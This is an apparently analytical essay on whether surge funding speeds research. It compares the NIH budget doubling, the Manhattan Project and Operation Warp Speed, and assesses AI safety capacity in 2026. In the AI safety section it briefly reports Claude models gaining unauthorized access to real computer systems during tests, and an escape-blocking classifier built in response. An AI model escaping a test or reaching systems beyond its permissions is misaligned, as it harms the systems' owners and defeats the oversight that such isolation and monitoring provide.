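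The same limit appears when the uncertainty is about time alone. Suppose that every approach to a problem will succeed eventually, but that each takes between two and six years, with every duration in between equally likely. If a funder runs n independent approaches at once, the first success comes on average after

2 + 4/(n + 1) years

The first success takes an average of 4 years with one approach, 3 years with three approaches in parallel, and 2.5 years with seven. The average never falls below two years, however many approaches are tried. If all the teams stop when the first one succeeds, the funder pays on average for 4 team-years with one approach, 9 with three and 17.5 with seven. Saving the first year more than doubles the cost, and saving the next six months nearly doubles it again.

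The approaches also have to differ from each other. Suppose each needs two years, plus a delay of up to two years that affects all of them, such as waiting for a model that shows the problem, plus a delay of up to two years of its own. One approach still takes 4 years on average, but the fastest of three now takes 3.5 and the fastest of seven takes 3.25. Teams that all learned the subject from the same few people may share assumptions and fail for the same reason, which would also reduce the gain from funding more of them.

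Spreading attempts over a few rounds is often better than making them all at once. Scherer calculated the best plans for a problem where each attempt takes up to a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and where a solution is worth $25,000 a year. If all attempts have to happen in the first year, the best plan is to make 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. With two rounds, the best plan allows up to 174 attempts, gives an 83 percent chance of success, and takes 1.42 years on average instead of one. The two-round plan is slower but substantially more profitable, because an early success makes the second round unnecessary. A third and a fourth round add little.

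Scherer assumed here that teams learn nothing from failed attempts except that they failed. If they learned more, a second round would be even more valuable. But when the time left after a warning is barely longer than one round, a funder has to choose all the approaches at the start.

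## What past surges in research spending bought

Three American cases give some idea of how much time governments save by spending huge sums on research in a hurry. People who believe that money buys speed usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Operation Warp Speed, which backed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. The usual example of a disappointing surge is the doubling of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The questions for each case are what the government spent, what already existed, what people did in parallel, and what nobody could hurry.

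### The doubling of the NIH budget

The NIH's annual budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. A coalition in Congress had asked for a doubling over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied what followed in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, because many people wanted a similar increase for other fields.

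Part of the increase only covered inflation. Adjusted for consumer prices, funding rose by 76 percent in five years, compared with 40 percent in the previous ten. The NIH has a price index for the salaries, supplies and equipment its grants pay for. These prices rose faster than consumer prices, so by this measure funding rose by 66 percent.

The NIH was well placed to spend more because it already had panels of scientists to judge proposals and awarded 26,882 research project grants in 1998. But according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, American agencies have to spend their research budgets within the year, and biomedical scientists had not expected such a large increase. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, recalls pressure to "get money out the door".

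*National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* (Lauer, Wang and Roychowdhury) reports that the number of research project grants rose 32 percent, to 35,513 in 2003. The average grant grew by about 15 percent after inflation. So roughly two thirds of the growth in this spending went into more projects and a third into larger ones.

All these projects needed staff at once. In American biomedical research, doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) do most of the experiments. A doctorate often takes six years or more, so hardly anyone who enrolled because of the doubling could finish before it ended. Laboratories had to hire people who were already trained, many of them from abroad. Much of the growth in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had earned their doctorates outside the United States.

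Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by only 18 percent, and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences by 13 percent. Both figures are far below the growth in funding, although they leave out doctoral students, technicians and equipment.

Students responded to the money, but with a delay. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) estimated that a 1 percent rise in the relative pay of biomedical scientists was associated with a 3.4 percent rise in new doctoral students. Each additional place funded by the NIH brought in about one more student the same year. Students seemed to react to the job market they saw when they enrolled, not the one they would face as graduates. Economists call this a cobweb pattern, first described in farming, where high prices one year lead to overplanting and low prices the next.

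People who earned doctorates in 2004 or later therefore started looking for jobs as budget growth slowed and then stopped. The budget rose by 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, and then not at all for two years. Adjusted for research prices, funding fell by 10.9 percent up to 2007. The share of new proposals that won a grant dropped from 24 percent in 2003 to 16 percent in 2006.

Scientists reacted by writing more proposals. Successful applicants needed an average of 2.1 submissions in 2007, up from 1.7 in 2003, and the share of them who succeeded on the first attempt fell from 51 to 28 percent. A second attempt could delay a project by about a year, and other scientists had to take time from their own work to review it. Research also lost some of the people trained during the surge. The NIH cut the number of senior scientists in its own laboratories by 9 percent. *Scientific Talent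 Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) links funding interruptions of more than 30 days to trained, grant-paid laboratory staff leaving work in the United States.

In a shorter article, *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen wrote that the slump "largely undid the increased funding". But by their own figures, funding rose 66 percent and then fell 10.9 percent, which left it 48 percent above where it began. Adjusted for consumer prices, NIH funding in 2007 was about 64 percent above its 1998 level, compared with about 35 percent if it had kept growing at the earlier pace. The career crisis still happened, because laboratories had hired and students had enrolled as if the surge would continue.

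### What the papers show

Freeman and Van Reenen struggled to find clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. They cite the biophysicist Frederick Sachs, who noted that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers also did not rise between 1995 and 2005, although their share of basic research funding did.

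Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with scientists who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to the number of papers scientists later published. The working paper *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller, 2018) estimates that a multi-billion-dollar influx into the NIH budget led scientists to publish 14 percent fewer papers, and argues that they chose safer projects.

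This evidence does not settle what the surge achieved. A count of papers treats a minor result and a major discovery as equal. Projects that began in 2002 might publish their main results five years later, after the data on shares of papers end. Jacob and Lefgren studied grants awarded between 1980 and 2000, so most of their evidence comes from before the surge. A scientist who narrowly missed an NIH grant may have found money elsewhere, which would make the grant look less useful than it was.

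We cannot observe what the NIH would have produced if it had received the same money more slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen argue from a model with convex adjustment costs, in which a gradual rise is always better. They say the data are "consistent with the notion" that the NIH would have produced more with a gradual rise, but admit they cannot rule out that the doubling led to more and better science. The data are equally consistent with the doubling having kept output growing when it would otherwise have slowed.

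By a rough calculation, raising real NIH funding by about 7.3 percent a year from 1998 would have spent the same total over the ten years to 2007 as the surge did. This assumes that funding grew evenly by 66 percent from 1998 to 2003 and then fell evenly by 10.9 percent up to 2007. On the steady path, funding in 2007 would have been 89 percent above its 1998 level instead of 48 percent, with no slump before then. But total spending from 1998 to the end of 2003 would have been 8 percent lower. A funder who needs results by 2003 may prefer the surge, while one who wants a healthy field in 2010 will prefer the steady path, provided that growth slows gently after 2007.

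A steady increase may also not be available. In 2007 Congress set spending targets that implied doubling the funding of three physical science agencies in seven years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of Efforts to Double Federal Funding for Physical Sciences*, by 2013 their actual funding was growing so slowly that it would take more than 22 years to double. Politicians who promise a long, gradual increase can change their minds every year. Supporters of medical research in 1998 may have been right to take the money while it was available, even if they would have spent it better over ten years.

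### Later evidence on medical research funding

In 2024 Sampat judged the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". It expanded medical research and gave many young scientists jobs, but it did little about older problems such as cautious reviewers and bias against newcomers. He partly blames the slump, and he calls his view an instinct because a proper comparison is difficult.

Studies of NIH grants in general are more favourable. Azoulay, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. An additional $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private firms. At that rate, the extra $13 billion a year that the NIH received by 2003 would have produced about 3,000 patents a year. But the calculation assumes money is as productive in a surge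 as at other times, which is the point in dispute.

Later research also examined the weaker projects that an agency funds only when it has plenty of money. Clancy, in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, describes a study that identified the 40 percent of grants with the worst review scores between 1980 and 2007. Sampat, in *Taking Stock*, a review of the evidence, reports that 51 percent of the drugs in this study, all approved between 2000 and 2023, had a patent citing at least one paper from such a grant. A citation does not show that the drug depended on the paper, and these grants produced at least a quarter of the cited research for only about 12 percent of the drugs. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the extra projects funded in a surge are worthless.

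Many of the people the surge trained probably also did useful work in companies, a benefit that counts of academic jobs leave out. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* followed scientists who began their fellowships between 1992 and 1994 and found that more of them went into industry than got tenured research positions.

The doubling seems to have bought a good deal of research, though probably at a higher cost per result than slower growth would have needed. Nobody has measured how much higher. The benefits also came late, which matters little to a funder of medicine in general but a great deal to a government with a deadline.

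### When new money becomes higher pay

The doubling also tests an older worry that bigger research budgets partly go to higher pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, observed that most research spending is salaries. If the number of trained scientists can hardly change in the short run, employers with more money bid up the pay of the same people.

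The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of scientists rises when their pay rises by 1 percent. If the number of scientists is proportional to pay raised to the power e, the total wage bill is proportional to pay raised to the power 1 + e. Doubling the wage bill then has these effects:

| Elasticity of supply, e | Pay multiplied by | Scientists multiplied by |
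|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.68 |

If the elasticity is 0, the whole increase goes into pay and the funder gets no additional research. The elasticity is low over one year and higher over ten, because new people have time to train. Raising spending quickly therefore makes each scientist more expensive, which adds to the loss from dividing the work among more people. If the elasticity is 1 and the exponent for parallel research is 0.7, doubling the wage bill increases the number of scientists by 41 percent but speeds up progress by only 27 percent.

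Goolsbee used American wage survey data and found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. He concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that about a quarter to a third of the apparent effect was higher pay. Private firms had to pay the higher wages too, so government projects displaced some private research.

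The pattern of the pay rises supports his explanation. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that Goolsbee found large effects on the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whom defence projects needed. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the raises. If a strong economy had caused the increases, their pay should have risen too.

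Other economists have looked for signs that public research displaces private research and mostly found the opposite. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from a think tank that favours such funding, cites Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson's review of more than 60 articles. They knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found a negative impact of public science. ITIF also cites a World Bank paper in which government funding significantly increased investment in research.

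This kind of evidence only partly answers Goolsbee's objection. If a government programme raises scientists' wages, a company that keeps the same staff will report higher research spending without doing any more research. Studies that measure spending can therefore count a pay rise as additional research. Patent counts avoid this problem, which is a reason to give more weight to Azoulay and colleagues' result.

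Blume-Kohout and Clack found that both the relative pay of biomedical scientists and the number employed rose with the NIH doubling. The budget grew 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices and 66 percent after adjusting for research prices, which implies that research prices rose only about 6 percent more than consumer prices over the five years. Even that may overstate the effect of the surge, since Lauer and colleagues show that research prices also outpaced general inflation in other years, up to 2012.

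Immigration is a likely reason pay rose so little. Universities could hire postdocs from abroad within months, so the supply of scientists could grow faster than six-year doctorates alone would allow. Defence laboratories often could not hire from abroad, because much of their research is open only to American citizens. Goolsbee found his strongest effects on pay in fields close to defence, so the cost of a surge depends partly on who is allowed to do the work.

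Higher pay also persuades students to enter the field and may keep experienced people from leaving. But in biomedical research, those benefits arrived about six years after the raise, by which time the funder had stopped increasing its budget.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's aim, unlike the NIH's, was to build an atomic bomb. The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge in September 1942, and his scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico 34 months later, on 16 July 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost about $1.9 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money.

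About 4 percent of the total, $74 million, went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Almost three quarters went into plants that produced the two possible explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. The project was thus mainly a construction programme and did not have to train many new physicists. Like the oil and gas projects that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied, it could buy much of what it needed from companies that already knew how to build large plants.

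The physicists had been training for decades. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, almost four years before Groves took over. Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and many other scientists had fled fascism in Europe before they worked on the bomb, so the United States gained expertise that other countries had paid for. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley had been building cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles, since the early 1930s, and he adapted the technology to separate uranium isotopes.

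The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran the largest uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. These firms brought engineers and managers who were used to working together.

Nobody knew in 1942 which way of producing the explosive would work, so the project pursued several at once, much as the theory of parallel paths recommends. One uranium plant used magnets, another pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, and a third used differences in temperature. Groves added the third in 1944. Reactors at Hanford made plutonium. The managers had dropped another method, the centrifuge, early on. None of the uranium plants could produce the explosive by itself in time, so in 1945 the operators ran the uranium through them in sequence, enriching it further at each one.

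Money could not hurry the discovery that ruled out Los Alamos's first plan for a plutonium bomb, which was to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In the spring of 1944, scientists there received their first samples of reactor-made plutonium and found that the atoms split spontaneously so often that such a bomb would fizzle. They couldn't have learned this before a suitable reactor existed. That summer the laboratory reorganized around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying this design since 1943, and the July 1945 test used it. Without that group, the bomb would probably have taken longer.

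The project also paid for safety margins that might have proved unnecessary. Physicists asked for 1,500 fuel tubes in the first Hanford reactor, but DuPont's engineers made room for 2,004. When the reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within days because a by-product of fission was absorbing neutrons. The operators overcame this by loading the additional tubes. A reactor built for only 1,500 would have needed rebuilding. Other spending bought much less. The magnetic plant cost about $480 million, and the government closed most of it by the end of 1946 because the gas process was cheaper.

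Even so, the Manhattan Project did not produce a bomb in time for the war with Germany, which surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Scientists had warned the government in 1939, but its first grant that year was only $6,000. An earlier start might have saved months at little cost, although much of the knowledge that made the later spending useful appeared only between 1940 and 1942.

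Wartime medicine followed a similar pattern with much less money. According to Sampat in *Taking Stock*, the government's Committee on Medical Research chose specific problems, coordinated the work and followed it through to trials and manufacturing. Its successes included mass-producing penicillin, which Alexander Fleming had discovered in 1928. Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime research office, emphasized that many of the war's advances relied on prewar basic research.

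Cassius Van Slyke, who ran the first NIH grants programme, wrote in 1946 that scientists had often had to sacrifice fundamental research to reach specific goals promptly, a loss that budgets do not record. A crash programme can use up promising ideas faster than researchers replace them, which is tolerable for three years but would be harmful for twenty.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed with a budget of about $10 billion, which grew to about $18 billion by October. It backed six Covid-19 vaccines, two for each of three technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not ruin the whole programme. Regulators authorized the first two, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and one from Moderna, in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken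 about four years.

Some of the fastest work on Covid-19 vaccines came before Operation Warp Speed. Moderna and NIH scientists chose the design of their vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020, two months before the government announced the programme.

Moderna and Pfizer could move so quickly because others had spent years on the main components of their vaccines. Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Scientists showed around 1990 that injecting mRNA into mice could make their cells produce the protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to change mRNA chemically so that the immune system did not overreact to it. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells, and regulators approved a drug that used them in 2018.

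The vaccines also depended on earlier work on the spike, the protein the coronavirus uses to enter cells. The isolated spike tends to change shape, and antibodies against the wrong shape protect poorly. Scientists working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that two small changes keep the spike in the right shape, and they published this in 2017. Moderna and Pfizer both used these changes. If the pandemic had started in 2010, the same $18 billion would probably not have bought these vaccines in eleven months.

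The government's money helped most in the later stages. A company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and builds up large-scale production only when it expects approval. This order saves money, since most experimental vaccines fail. With the government paying, companies prepared large trials while small ones were still running, and manufactured doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw its doses away.

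Some of the vaccines failed or came too late to matter much in the emergency. The AstraZeneca vaccine never received American authorization, though many other countries used it. Sanofi and GSK had to repeat an early trial because their first version produced a weak response in older people. Novavax received authorization only in 2022. Because the programme had six vaccines on different schedules, it did not need any particular one to succeed.

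The trials had a minimum length. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and regulators asked for a median of two months of safety data after the second dose, so nearly three months were fixed however many volunteers took part. The trial also had to run until enough people had caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Pfizer recruited about 44,000 people, and its final analysis was based on 170 cases. The large number of volunteers and the rise in infections that autumn both produced cases sooner. With fewer infections, the same trial would have taken longer at the same cost.

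Production was harder to speed up than the programme's planners hoped. They had aimed for 300 million doses by January 2021, but by the end of that month companies had released only about 64 million. At a plant in Baltimore that made vaccines for two companies, workers contaminated about 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with ingredients from the other company's vaccine. Inspectors found that the firm running the plant had not trained its staff adequately, among other failings. The government could pay for the plant's capacity much faster than the firm could turn new workers into experienced ones.

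Pfizer's case partly shows what would have happened without the programme. The company took no government money for development, and it received authorization a week before Moderna, which had received nearly $1 billion for development. But Pfizer was one of the largest drug companies in the world, and in July the government had promised to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine worked. Moderna had never brought a product to market and could hardly have paid for a 30,000-person trial and large-scale production by itself. The money probably did more to increase the number of successful vaccines and doses than to speed up the first success.

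### The conditions for buying speed

The three cases differ on more than the size of the budget:

| | NIH doubling | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | From $14 billion to $27 billion a year over five years | About $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | About $18 billion by October 2020 |
| Already in place | A large grant system and a limited number of trained scientists | Nuclear physicists, cyclotron technology and large industrial firms | mRNA, the stabilized spike, drug companies and trial networks |
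| Done in parallel | Thousands of separate projects | Several ways to make bomb material | Six vaccines, with trials and production overlapping |
| Hard to hurry | Doctoral training | Learning how reactor-made plutonium behaves | Safety data, infections in the trials, and skilled production |

The successful programmes had a defined target. Groves could tell whether a plant was producing enough uranium, and everyone agreed on what a working vaccine was. This let managers drop failing approaches and move people to better ones. The NIH, by contrast, aimed to spend more on good research in general. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize the doubling on these grounds, arguing that policy should aim at a lasting level of research activity rather than a rate of spending. A 1955 review of the NIH, quoted in *Taking Stock*, had already contrasted weapons, where success "can come by plan and design", with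 medicine, where an accidental discovery may decide the matter.

Having a target also affects how people judge a programme. The bomb and the vaccines were easy to see, while the benefits of the NIH doubling are scattered over thousands of papers, drugs and careers, so some of the contrast between success and disappointment reflects how visible the results were. The comparison is also unfair to the NIH because the later programmes in each field used knowledge that open-ended research had produced.

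A target is not enough when the underlying knowledge is missing. In 1997 President Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine within ten years and announced a new research centre at the NIH to help develop it. The goal was as clear as Warp Speed's, and the deadline was much more generous. There is still no vaccine, mainly because HIV changes quickly and hides in the body's cells, and nobody has found a way round this. More factories or larger trials could not have helped before scientists had a vaccine worth testing.

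The third condition is having several approaches that can be pursued in parallel, which helps most when they do not share a weakness. The six Warp Speed vaccines used three technologies, but all six targeted the spike protein, so a mistake about the spike could have made them all fail. Years of earlier work on related viruses made that risk small.

Finally, both programmes could afford to waste money. Groves closed or abandoned expensive plants, and the American government bought vaccine doses that it might have had to destroy. This made sense because delay was so harmful. The pandemic probably cost the American economy more every month than Warp Speed cost in total. An ordinary research agency has to defend each failed project to Congress, and has good reason not to pay twice for the same result. Tolerating waste doesn't replace the other conditions, though, because paying for a third plant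 helps only if somebody knows how to design one.

Three cases cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient, and people remember the Manhattan Project and Warp Speed because they worked. A fair test would include crash programmes that met all four conditions and failed, which are harder to find in the histories. The conditions are more convincing as explanations of why particular steps within each programme went fast or slowly. Warp Speed shortened the wait for factories and for the next trial, but not the two months of safety data. The Manhattan Project built its plants in about two years, but had to wait for a reactor to learn that its first plutonium design would not work.

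The AIDS centre, which opened during the NIH doubling, shows how poorly a target can predict what research will be good for. It missed its own deadline, but scientists there and their collaborators made the changes that stabilized the coronavirus spike. An evaluator counting AIDS vaccines in 2007 would have called the centre a failure, and nobody could have known then that its work would help to end a pandemic fourteen years later.

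## What an emergency budget could buy for AI safety

AI safety has less to start from than the Manhattan Project or Operation Warp Speed had. Its capacity consists of senior researchers, evaluators who test models, security engineers, tested methods, secure facilities, trust between developers and inspectors, and officials who understand the subject. Money can enlarge some of these stocks within weeks but others hardly at all within three years. Events in 2026 give some evidence about which are which.

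### How many people work on AI safety

By one count, AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. To get these figures, the author searched the web with an AI research tool, visited each organization's website and estimated how many people there worked on safety. The resulting list has 70 technical entries and 45 others.

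By these figures, technical staff grew by 26 percent a year, close to the 27 percent in the illustrative model of a field that trains its own experts. Staff in policy and advocacy grew by about 70 percent a year, though a more thorough search may explain part of that growth.

The count is too high in some places and too low in others. A researcher at one of the listed centres said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10, and that many Chinese groups were missing. An employee of a Cambridge institute credited with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One organization is listed twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Nobody seems to have produced a better figure since. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the published evidence up to April, still regarded a 2023 estimate as the latest good one.

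### Many trainees and few mentors

Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. So the field has no shortage of able beginners, and an emergency budget that paid only for more fellowships would expand the part of the field that is already growing fastest.

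AI safety is short of people who can supervise junior researchers. In late 2025 MATS, which runs one of the field's best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Even organizations with money to spend therefore hire almost exclusively people who can work independently from the start. Three-month fellowships are often too short to show who can do that, so employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know.

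As a rough estimate, if half of the 600 technical staff can mentor and each takes two trainees, there would be 600 places for at least 2,000 graduates a year.

MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and only a few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS would also benefit from the conclusion that the field needs better training programmes. But its interviewees included employers who would gain from hiring more people if they could, and Zurek's review found the same shortage in other sources.

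Money or a change in the rules would ease some of the obstacles. A few large organizations told MATS that they had room for new staff but that internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Zurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. If managers from other fields took over planning and staff problems, each senior researcher could probably supervise more people. Experienced heads of operations are scarce too, and an organization without one may be unable to grow.

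Somebody also has to decide who gets the money. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and that they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 45 of them gave away $300 million, each would be responsible for almost $7 million. An emergency budget of $3 billion would raise that to $67 million. AI safety has nothing comparable to the NIH's panels of reviewers.

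Grantmaking teams can grow quickly, though. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, tripled in the same time. Zurek guesses that faster growth would reduce quality.

### High pay and unfilled posts

METR is the clearest case of an organization that can't hire as fast as its funding allows. In August 2026 its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was held back by a lack of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees, up from 31 in the 2025 count, and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay all 35 people the top salary for four years.

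An older, undated METR advertisement offered research engineers between $180,000 and $420,000. The jobs may not be the same, but the top salary is now about 20 percent higher and the team has barely grown, as one would expect from Goolsbee's argument about research budgets.

金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) gives a longer account of the interview in Chinese. In it, Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger. METR's president, Chris Painter, was more hopeful. He thought that if the industry agreed on standards or the government set clear rules, more employees of AI companies might join METR, and the field could grow very fast. METR's salaries are similar to the companies', but it cannot offer shares. If Painter is right, the shortage is partly a lack of willing people, and a law requiring outside audits might do more to relieve it than another $71 million.

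Hiring an engineer from a product team adds someone to the AI safety field, but hiring a researcher from another safety team does not. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving for METR, which is a move within the field. Someone involved in METR's hiring has written that only two or three of its staff had full-time jobs in technical AI safety before they joined, though a reader replied that about half of the people named had been around the field for four to eight years.

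### Moving engineers who already have the skills

Companies can move faster than nonprofits because they already employ thousands of engineers. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer.

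This surge came before the July incidents, so the company was responding to its own forecast, not to a public warning. The work went quickly because the engineers already knew the company's systems and much of it was standard security practice, such as blocking outgoing network traffic by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems.

But the spring surge had not covered the kind of test that went wrong. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Another organization's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. More engineers would probably not have helped, because the difficulty was knowing where to look.

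Anthropic closed much of the gap within a month of learning about it. It built a classifier that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation, and wrote rules for outside testers. It could not explain the models' behaviour as quickly, and at the end of August it was still investigating whether they had recognized that the systems they attacked were real.

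Anthropic had also run short of human judgement earlier in the year. By spring it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks models practise on, faster than it could check them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It solved the shortage of reviewers partly by reducing their workload.

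### Government money and government posts

Britain announced its £220 million about three months after the Hugging Face attack. The £120 million for the AI Security Institute is roughly two years of its budget, judging by a comparison in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The institute already had about 75 people working on safety in the 2025 count, and they should help it absorb new staff.

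The United States appointed officials to lead its AI effort before it found money for the work. On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists four leaders who already held senior positions: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). These busy officials will need longer to learn a technical subject than the president needed to appoint them.

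Meanwhile, the American agency that tests AI models was losing people. The agency, part of the Commerce Department and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reports that a new director lasted only days in April, that his successor resigned within months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The move may bring the centre closer to decision-makers, but it would not add evaluators.

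In June, before the incidents, a House committee advanced a bill that would put the centre into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Authorization does not itself provide money, and on 20 November the parties were still deadlocked over the whole federal budget for 2027 (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026). By the end of the month, House members had formed an AI safety caucus meant to help Congress respond quickly to incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It will draw on its members' existing contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

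New officials also need knowledge that is hard to find in writing. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how agencies and Congress work, and that people learn this mainly through mentors and government internships. An emergency budget could pay for internships, but the agencies would need experienced staff with time to teach.

### Methods and trust

Evaluation methods become less useful as models improve, which makes them a stock with a large leak in the bathtub model. METR is known for measuring the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a job advertisement, METR described its current set of tasks as close to saturation, meaning that the best models can do nearly all of them. It expected to run the replacement set on models over the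 next 6 to 18 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR took about a year to build trust with Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Six researchers received company laptops and office space, and METR can publish its findings without the company's approval (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Other evaluators have less access. A new institute with a large budget could rent office space, but it would not have a year's record of handling confidential material carefully.

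Evaluators with such access also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had probed its systems in May, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Money can meet this need fairly quickly, because security firms sell much of what a small organization lacks.

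The table sorts the stocks from the quickest to the slowest. Most of the times come from a single case, so they are rough.

| Stock | Time needed to enlarge it with money | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Weeks to months | Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers |
| Secure facilities | About a month for better isolation of tests, longer for buildings | Anthropic's changes in August |
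| Tested methods | 6 to 18 months, then again for later models | METR's replacement for its time-horizon tasks |
| Trust | About a year, if the inspector already has a record | METR's reviews before it got access to Anthropic |
| Evaluators | A year or more | METR's growth from about 31 to 35 people |
| Informed officials | Days to appoint, probably years to train | The Super Intelligence Force and MATS's interviews |
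| Senior researchers | Several years | The shortage of mentors |

Because these stocks depend on one another, a budget that triples the security staff but adds no evaluators may produce few additional evaluations.

### Three years instead of five

If a warning leaves only three years for the five-year programme from the time-cost formula (two fixed years, three compressible years and an exponent of 0.5), the managers have one year to do three years of compressible work. They need to triple yearly progress, which takes nine times the ordinary rate of spending. If they had started two years earlier, they would not have needed to increase spending.

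| Years left | Rate of spending on the compressible part | Total cost of that part, in years of ordinary spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 time | 3 |
| 4 | 2.25 times | 4.5 |
| 3 | 9 times | 9 |
| 2.5 | 36 times | 18 |
| 2 or less | Impossible | – |

The first year of delay costs an extra 1.5 years of ordinary spending, and the second costs another 4.5. The ninefold spending rate depends on the assumptions. The managers would need four times the ordinary rate if only one year were fixed and four were compressible, or 4.8 times if two years were fixed and the exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5.

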